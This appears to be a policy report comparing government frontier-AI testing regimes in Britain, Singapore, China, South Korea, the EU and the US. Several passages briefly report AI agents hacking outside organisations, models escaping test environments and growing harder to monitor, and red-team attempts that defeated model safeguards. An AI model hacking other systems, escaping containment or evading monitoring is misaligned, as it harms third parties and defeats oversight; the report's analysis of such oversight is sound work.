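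Agreements between two countries can go further. The partnership Britain and the United States signed in April 2024 covers joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models. Britain has since agreed to work more closely with Australia and Germany. If such agreements included access to unreleased models, a smaller country could contribute specialists to a British test without negotiating with every developer itself, though it would still depend on Britain's relations with those developers.

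CEPA warns that companies could face overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards. That worry is reasonable for binding rules, but at present too little testing is a more obvious problem than overlap. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes, yet only one institute outside the United States got access to Mythos.

### Did a test ever change a release?

The best example is the British institute's testing of GPT-5. Before OpenAI released the model in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with developing biological weapons. CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before the release. If this is right, voluntary testing with no legal power behind it removed a serious danger that the developer had missed.

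The evidence for it is thin, however. CEPA does not say how testers confirmed the repairs or whether the launch had to wait for them. The details of a biological weapons test have to stay secret, so outsiders can't easily check. Most of the institute's published results on named models concern hacking or unwanted behaviour, where it can safely reveal more.

Fixing a dozen vulnerabilities also doesn't make a model secure. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes tests of 22 models in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards. They found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one for every 29 attempts, and every model was vulnerable.

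The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less reassuring. With suitable software tools, the model matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails*. Publicly known tricks defeated its safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the upgraded model in October 2024, and the two institutes published their findings in November.

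A regulator with the power to block Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release would have faced a hard decision. The testers noted that other models had similar weaknesses, so a rule strict enough to block this one might also have blocked nearly every rival. Because testing was voluntary, nobody had to decide how serious a weakness must be to block a release.

Two more recent cases are less clear. Anthropic held back Mythos on its own judgement, so that decision can't be credited to the British evaluation. OpenAI described the supply-chain findings in GPT-6 Astra's system card, the safety report it published at launch. This usefully informed users about the problem but did not in itself fix it.

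None of these four cases shows that an institute's finding delayed a launch. The GPT-5 case suggests that companies will act on a finding when the fix is specific and can be made in time. It offers little evidence of what they would do if the only fix were to wait six months.

### Can the institutes keep their access and independence?

Companies can end their cooperation at any time, and the British institute cannot impose its decisions on them or on its own government. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, sees the industry's enthusiasm for voluntary tests as part of an effort to avoid strict American and British rules. Civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its earlier safety commitments because of a new way of releasing models.

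The institutes' access has grown so far. The US institute had agreements with two companies in 2024 and now has them with five. Britain signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026. But the number of agreements doesn't show which models companies chose not to submit, and companies can easily cooperate while little is at stake.

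OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. It may be willing to be scrutinized, or it may prefer a friendly tester to a regulator. Its later request for mandatory testing makes the first explanation a little more likely.

Publishing test results gives an institute some influence even without legal power, because a developer has to explain a bad result to its customers. The British institute still has this influence, but the American one gave it up when it stopped publishing.

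The US institute is also more exposed to politics. In April 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, held the job for four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

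Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a bigger budget could let the institute test more models, while closer ties to the president could make it harder to publish unfavorable results.

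Britain also changed its institute's name, from "Safety" to "Security", in February 2025, but the change seems to have affected its work less. The institute has since published research on how AI persuades people and on chatbots that flatter their users, neither of which is a security subject in the narrow sense.

Britain and the United States began with almost the same voluntary model, within four months of each other. Britain's institute can now build new tests, publish embarrassing results and admit its own mistakes, while the American one has signed up more companies but published much less. The access they negotiated can't explain the difference, since four of the companies are the same. Money and political support probably explain more of it. Congress could secure both better than an agreement with a developer can, by giving the American institute a reliable budget, a director with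 a fixed term and a duty to publish its findings with the dangerous details removed.

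## Where has voluntary testing fed into binding law?

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier models, but no British law requires developers to submit models for testing. Other governments have binding rules but far less testing experience. We can compare governments by whether voluntary testing came first, whether the law now requires tests, and whether that law uses methods, staff or testing firms from the voluntary period. The last criterion is needed because a law can follow a voluntary scheme without using anything from it.

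### Britain: testing without a statute

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but more than two years later the government had not passed such a law. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

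In November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Britain plans to promote it during its G20 presidency in 2027. As a statement of principles, the compact would not be legally binding, so each country that agreed to it would need legislation before it could compel developers to follow it.

Britain has some of the best testers in any government, so a shortage of them can't explain the delay. This counts against the idea that a law follows naturally once officials know how to test. The institute's success may have made a law seem unnecessary, but ministers may instead have wanted to attract AI companies or avoid a quarrel with Washington.

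### Singapore: standards and accredited testers

Singapore has no general AI law either. Its officials are instead trying to turn their toolkits into an international standard and to build a market of recognised testing firms.

In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming. More than 35 national delegations were due to discuss the proposal at a meeting in Singapore. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposal builds on the AI Verify toolkit, the Starter Kit and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Most of the testing method presumably comes from the Starter Kit, since AI Verify's own technical tests can't test generative AI.

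The proposed standard is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. That would help, because three government institutes once got noticeably different maths scores from the same model, partly due to different output limits. But the announcement mentions no thresholds for passing, and it concerns generative AI in general rather than severe risks.

An ISO standard is not binding until a law or contract refers to it. Trade rules make this more likely, because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade generally requires governments to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A method developed in Singapore could therefore become compulsory in another country before it does in Singapore. ISO members would first have to approve the standard, which often takes about three years.

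The AI Verify Foundation announced its first accredited testing firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). A firm applies for recognition of particular testing services, and the foundation checks its competence against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also lists a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore among the requirements, and firms pay no fee.

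The programme accredits firms that test generative AI applications. Each accreditation covers only specific skills, as IMDA's chief executive stressed in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). It doesn't guarantee that an application is safe, and a test doesn't cover changes a company makes afterwards. Accreditation also doesn't show that a firm can judge whether a frontier model would help someone make a weapon.

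Singapore's accreditation did grow out of voluntary testing in the sandbox, whose 30 applications came from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The first accredited firms include AIDX and Knovel, which handled nearly half of the sandbox's newest cases. The sandbox also contributed to a new starter kit for testing AI agents, which IMDA released on the day it named the firms. Testers using the kit examine both what an agent does throughout a task and its final output, a practice the government institutes had learnt in their joint exercises.

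No company has to use any of this. Accreditation is optional for testing firms, and their customers are free to hire another firm or skip testing. Singapore has binding rules for some products that contain AI. For example, a manufacturer generally has to register medical software with the Health Sciences Authority before selling it and provide evidence that it works. That duty comes from medical device law and doesn't depend on AI Verify. Singapore appears to have no rule that requires anyone to test a frontier model for severe risks.

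### China: compulsory tests from the start

China made testing compulsory less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Companies that don't offer their models to the public are exempt.

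China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the detailed method later, in a February 2024 technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A revised version became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so companies are formally free to ignore it. But the assessment itself is compulsory, and a company that departs from the government's standard takes a considerable risk.

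The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need to be especially reliable. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In an assessment, testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In two further samples, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

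AI Verify and Inspect have no fixed pass marks like these. The limit on refusals is sensible too, because it stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The main threshold is fairly lenient, since a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. A company can also assess itself with questions it wrote, so two companies with the same score may have taken tests of very different difficulty. Officials provide some check on this because they also question the models, according to the Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024).

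These tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. The 2024 document advised companies to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for misuse for malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these. A model could therefore meet every numerical requirement and still be very good at hacking.

China's experience shows that a government can require a test before settling the method, without a long voluntary stage. But Chinese officials had the advantage of having supervised online content for decades. They knew what they wanted to block, and graders can assess answers about politics without a secure laboratory. No government has comparable experience of testing whether an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen.

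### South Korea: a new institute and a new law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they did so. They can choose their own tests and don't need an outside tester.

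The penalties are weak. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, and the highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). A frontier developer could easily spend more than that on a single evaluation.

The act gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis to research risks and develop evaluation methods, but companies have no duty to let it test their models. The institute opened in November 2024, and parliament passed the act a month later, so legislators can't have learnt much from its tests. The institute has since gained experience, including in its joint study with Singapore on data leaks. If the ministry later wants to specify tests, the institute can help write them.

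### The European Union: compulsory evaluation, mostly by developers

The EU has gone furthest towards binding tests of frontier models. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". These are mainly models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can add models trained with less compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, lists the duties as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating risks, reporting incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Article 55 requires the evaluation to include adversarial testing, also called red teaming.

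The provider can do all of this testing itself. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider can't find suitable experts. The first exception should rarely help a company whose new model is much more capable than anything before it, but the second could matter a great deal because qualified testers are scarce. According to CSIS, industry complained that the requirement went beyond the act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

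The code is therefore soft law attached to a binding statute. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission promises to place more trust in companies that sign. Those that don't can expect more questions and must still show in some other way that they meet their legal duties. This gives companies a much stronger reason to follow the code than to use a toolkit in a country where no law backs it.

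#### The Commission's power to test

The duties on providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the act sets the same maximum for refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives it as 1%.

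The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for these evaluations. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging so the company can't see the tests.

Some of these powers closely resemble what the British institute asked developers for in 2024, including a promise not to log its tests. The institute's list also included fine-tuning, which European testers could do themselves if they had a model's weights. The regulation doesn't cite the list, and any competent tester might ask for the same things, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. British and EU officials have also run hacking tests together, which gave them a chance to share what they had learnt.

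The regulation deals with conflicts of interest more thoroughly than Singapore's accreditation does. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably unavoidable in such a small field.

A developer still doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and early evidence that the developer has broken the act. To use this power before a release, officials would have to learn about the danger in time. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but much of what it then learns will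 come from their own tests.

#### What the AI Office has done since August

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office can use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

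By October, the EU AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during the summer. It did so because the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is a small but clear example of what a binding power adds. A voluntary institute can ask again if it finds a company's answer inadequate, but it can't fine the company for refusing.

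The case also exposed a possible gap in the act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. If the act applies only to models on the market, a developer could have a serious accident while testing an unreleased model and not have to explain it to the AI Office.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties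 depend on what providers declare about themselves. After three months of requests, the Commission had apparently not yet published an evaluation of any model.

#### Where Europe's testing skill comes from

The Commission has bought much of its expertise from outside. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that it invited bids in May 2025 for technical help worth €9 million. The work covers weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, among other risks. If all the contracts last three years, as the one on weapons does, they will cost €3 million a year. That is a small fraction of the British institute's budget, though the AI Office also has its own staff.

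A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will propose risk thresholds, develop benchmarks and red team frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026). The thresholds could be especially useful because AI Verify, Inspect and the British institute have not specified how much dangerous ability is too much.

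One member of the consortium, SecureBio, specialises in biological threats. SecureBio (2026) describes this as its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from CAISI in the United States. CAISI has no power to compel anyone, but it helped pay for expertise that a European regulator now uses to enforce a law. This is some of the best evidence that voluntary testing can help prepare for binding tests, although the law belongs to a different government.

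Outside contractors only partly solve the staffing problem, because the AI Office still needs its own people to choose which model to examine, judge the contractor's work and defend a decision in court. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 staff by 2030.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new starting date for European rules on high-risk applications, such as recruitment software, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU will have enforced its rules on frontier models for more than a year before most of these rules begin, so a country doesn't have to master application testing before it regulates frontier models.

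### California, New York and Illinois: promises with penalties

Three American states have turned companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and control severe risks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois begins to phase in its duties on the same date but does not require the framework until 2028.

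Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for later ones.

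Outsiders can't easily tell which models these laws cover. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models from xAI and OpenAI above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more above the EU's lower threshold. Developers often don't disclose how much computing power they use, so the list probably leaves out several models.

None of the three laws requires an outside test. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves much of the choice to the developer, whose framework must describe its approach to setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and to using third parties to assess risks. With each new model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently report that and comply. The law forbids materially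 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it does more to make companies report their tests honestly than to improve the tests themselves.

#### How outside evaluation fell out of the bills

Legislators in California and New York considered going further by requiring outside evaluation. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally included this requirement, but the sponsors removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and dropped it before the final version. The year before, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill. A bill in Michigan still includes outside evaluation, but it is a long way from becoming law.

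Supporters of voluntary schemes can fairly say that companies' frameworks gave legislators a model to require by law, and that three states did so within about ten months. Critics can fairly respond that legislators mostly kept what companies were already doing and removed what the companies resisted. The critics' point is more worrying for severe risks, because outside testing is how a regulator would find out that a developer's own tests were too weak.

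#### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, starting in January 2028. The bill calls for an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks, which is a different task from testing a model, although CSIS treats the requirement as an obligation to use third-party evaluators.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to delay any model that solves 80% of a set of hacking challenges, and its newest model solves 70%. The auditor can check that the company ran the test and followed its rule, but doesn't have to rerun the test or assess whether better elicitation would have raised the score to 85% or whether 80% is a sensible limit. When the chemical industry introduced outside certification of its members' procedures, researchers found no discernible effect on pollution. Illinois audits could likewise have little effect if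 companies write undemanding frameworks, although here the state can fine a developer that breaks the law.

Under the bill, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor must get access to all the material that the audit reasonably requires. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and decides what to redact before sending the report to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The bill does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

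Finding auditors may be difficult. Latham & Watkins warn that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Organisations that already test models voluntarily are obvious candidates, and they have 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits to prepare. Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification organisations would be feasible there.

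Illinois also lets a developer comply with its law by following a federal law or guidance document that the state accepts as equivalent, as long as that law or document also requires independent audits. Under a separate Illinois bill, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet one of the bill's requirements by signing certain agreements with a federal agency. That provision does not affect the duties in SB 315.

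California still has to decide how to put its law, SB 53, into practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check the companies' claims. It concludes that this approach will work only if California has a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. There is a lot of competition for the people needed to do this work. Of the report's contributors, one has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

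### The answers compared

| Jurisdiction | Did voluntary testing come first? | Does the law require tests? | Does it use earlier methods, staff or testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, of frontier models since 2023 | No statute | No British law to use them; EU access rules resemble what British testers requested |
| Singapore | Yes, of applications since 2022 | No general duty; some product laws require evidence | Yes, in a proposed standard and an accreditation programme, both voluntary |
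| China | No long voluntary stage | Yes, of public chatbots' answers, with pass marks; not of severe risks | Officials wrote most of the method after the duty began |
| South Korea | Only briefly | Requires risk assessment but leaves the method to developers; no fines for at least a year | The law gives the existing institute a role, without a right to test |
| European Union | Partly; methods were still developing when the law passed | Yes, by the developer; the Commission can also run its own | Yes, through contractors, one of which had worked for the US institute |
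| California and New York | Yes, by companies under their own frameworks | No specified or outside test; developers must publish and follow a framework | The laws adopt the format of companies' frameworks |
| Illinois | Yes, by companies under their own frameworks | No specified or outside test; yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Same format; existing testers could become auditors |

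## Is voluntary testing in the United States becoming compulsory?

No federal law requires developers to let anyone test a frontier model before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests. But that same month, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own at the government's request. In September, six companies signed a White House safety accord that had no penalties. Officials were putting pressure on developers even though Congress had not decided which models need testing or what should happen to a model that does badly.

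### Executive Order 14409

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. In early May, when CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies, Axios noted reports that the administration was considering clearing new models before release. The original proposal was for a 90-day review, according to the law firm Fenwick's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

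A participating developer first gives the government access to its "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. It then releases the model to trusted partners, which it selects with the government, and usually to the public after that. The partner stage is partly meant to protect critical infrastructure. For example, a power company could use a model that is good at finding security flaws to repair its systems before criminals can use the same model to attack them. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last, so the public may have to wait much longer than 30 days.

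A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines whether a model is covered. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American systems, is well qualified to judge that ability. But a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at helping someone make a pathogen might never be covered. CAISI's agreements are broader, since its tests also deal with biosecurity and chemical weapons.

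The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, as Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu worries that nobody outside the process with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The concern is realistic, because Singapore's institute found a fault in its software only after the American and British institutes had run the same test, even though the test used primary-school maths questions.

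The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

The White House order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section. The government kept its existing powers under other laws, and the administration used one of them ten days later.

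### How two models disappeared for 19 days

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, perhaps because an online service can't easily check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government had worked with the company in the meantime to strengthen security.

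Anthropic's customers learned without warning that the government could cut off a supplier they depended on. The government had published no criteria for the decision and defined no way to get the models reinstated, as De Mooy (2026) complained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

The episode showed that the federal government has more power to block a frontier model than Executive Order 14409 suggests. Export controls are still a poor substitute for a testing law. They are designed to stop foreigners from obtaining sensitive technology, but an American criminal could also misuse a model. The government also acted only after the release, and there was no public threshold that Anthropic could have checked the model against beforehand.

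Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is highly critical of the administration, concedes that officials may have had legitimate reasons for the action against Mythos. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* contains a darker explanation, that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. The Defense Department had been fighting the company in court over whether to call it a "supply chain risk". That dispute is a possible motive, but it doesn't prove that the security fears were false. Published test results could have helped outsiders judge between the two explanations.

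### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still off the market. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want such government involvement to become the "long-term default".

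The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. The partner stage lasted 13 days. If officials had used the full 30 days that the order allows before that stage, the public would have waited 43 days after the government got the model.

A thirty-day wait could be useful, since it is about long enough for the British institute's light and standard tests, though not for its most demanding ones. But the government hasn't said what it tested during the 13 days or whether the results affected its approval, so we can't know whether the delay made GPT-5.6 any safer.

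### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that these events amount to a "de facto" licensing system, and he lists what outsiders don't know about it (Conner, 2026). In a separate article for the think tank, he argues that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the company may release it to everyone. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 only two weeks later.

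Critics with different politics reached much the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order creates an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) says some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

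There is a good case against calling this licensing. According to Just Security, the order could not lawfully have created a permit requirement without statutory support, and courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to do so. OpenAI could legally have refused the request it received. A licensing system would also apply to every developer of a covered model, but the known restrictions affected two companies within a single month and ended within three weeks. In July, Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, much as developers are meant to do under a voluntary scheme. Export controls are an older power that Congress created for security threats, so using them once in an emergency does not make every later request an order.

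The legal part of this defence only works if somebody sues. OpenAI would have had to sue the government to avoid what turned out to be a 13-day delay. Fenwick also notes that the government is a significant customer for many AI developers. A company in that position will often comply with a request it could refuse, especially after seeing a rival lose its best models for 19 days.

In June the administration had much of the influence of a licensing authority, but "licensing" is still slightly the wrong word. A proper licensing system would also protect developers by telling them the standard in advance, giving reasons for decisions and allowing appeals, and they had none of these protections. "Voluntary" was clearly misleading too, at least for OpenAI.

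### The framework that only some companies have seen

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. They met the deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but refused to publish it.

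Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials, rather than a single agency, will review each model. The models will stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

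Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This avoids the uncertainty of testing an earlier "proxy" version, an option the British institute had considered. But it leaves a company less time to fix a serious fault, and its staff may already have used the model for months.

One reported rule would partly address that last problem by limiting employees' access to the model during the 30-day review. Nolan thinks "employees" probably means the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which many earlier proposals ignored even though a model can cause damage before its release. But the limit would begin only when the developer handed the model over.

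#### Complaints from smaller and open-source developers

Smaller developers complained that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in private. The framework leaves out open models, and some open-source developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, and nobody yet has figures to show which is larger.

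Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The government therefore has more reason to test open models before release than closed ones. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that, as Nolan points out, worry Washington most, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway.

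#### Attempts to open the framework

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only companies can read it. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). The campaign group Protect Democracy had requested the framework under freedom of information rules and went to court to enforce its request (Allen, September 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

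The secrecy matters outside the United States too. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, access could end for the British institute, the only foreign body that examined Mythos when Anthropic first held it back. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had early access as trusted partners in August, but officials had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access is valuable because it lets a company repair its systems or build products before its competitors can.

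### The accord of 29 September

By September the case for some kind of control had become much stronger. In July OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and several industry leaders had called for slower development. On 29 September, Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting and has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

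Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology and for attempts to enter other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
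3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

None of the layers includes a government tester. The outside auditor checks the company's controls, and doing so may or may not require testing a model directly. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the company has no duty to publish them.

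The accord also has no announced means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes unanswered questions.

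The accord improves on the 2023 White House commitments in one respect. In addition to testing, which the earlier commitments promised, it requires someone to check the company's controls and someone senior to be told the findings. A chief executive who ignored an auditor's warning would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known. Still, these checks only help if managers act on bad news. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack.

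### What Congress has proposed

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a compulsory alternative that would have given the government access to frontier models 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz objected and stopped it. The Senate can skip a formal vote only if no senator objects, so a single opponent can easily delay a bill, and Cruz's objection shows little about how much support this one has.

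This bill was separate from the Secure AI Development Act, which Sen. Mark Warner had announced in July. That act would require developers to test their most advanced models in a secure environment before deployment, according to Warner's office (2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that Warner's July proposals would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release.

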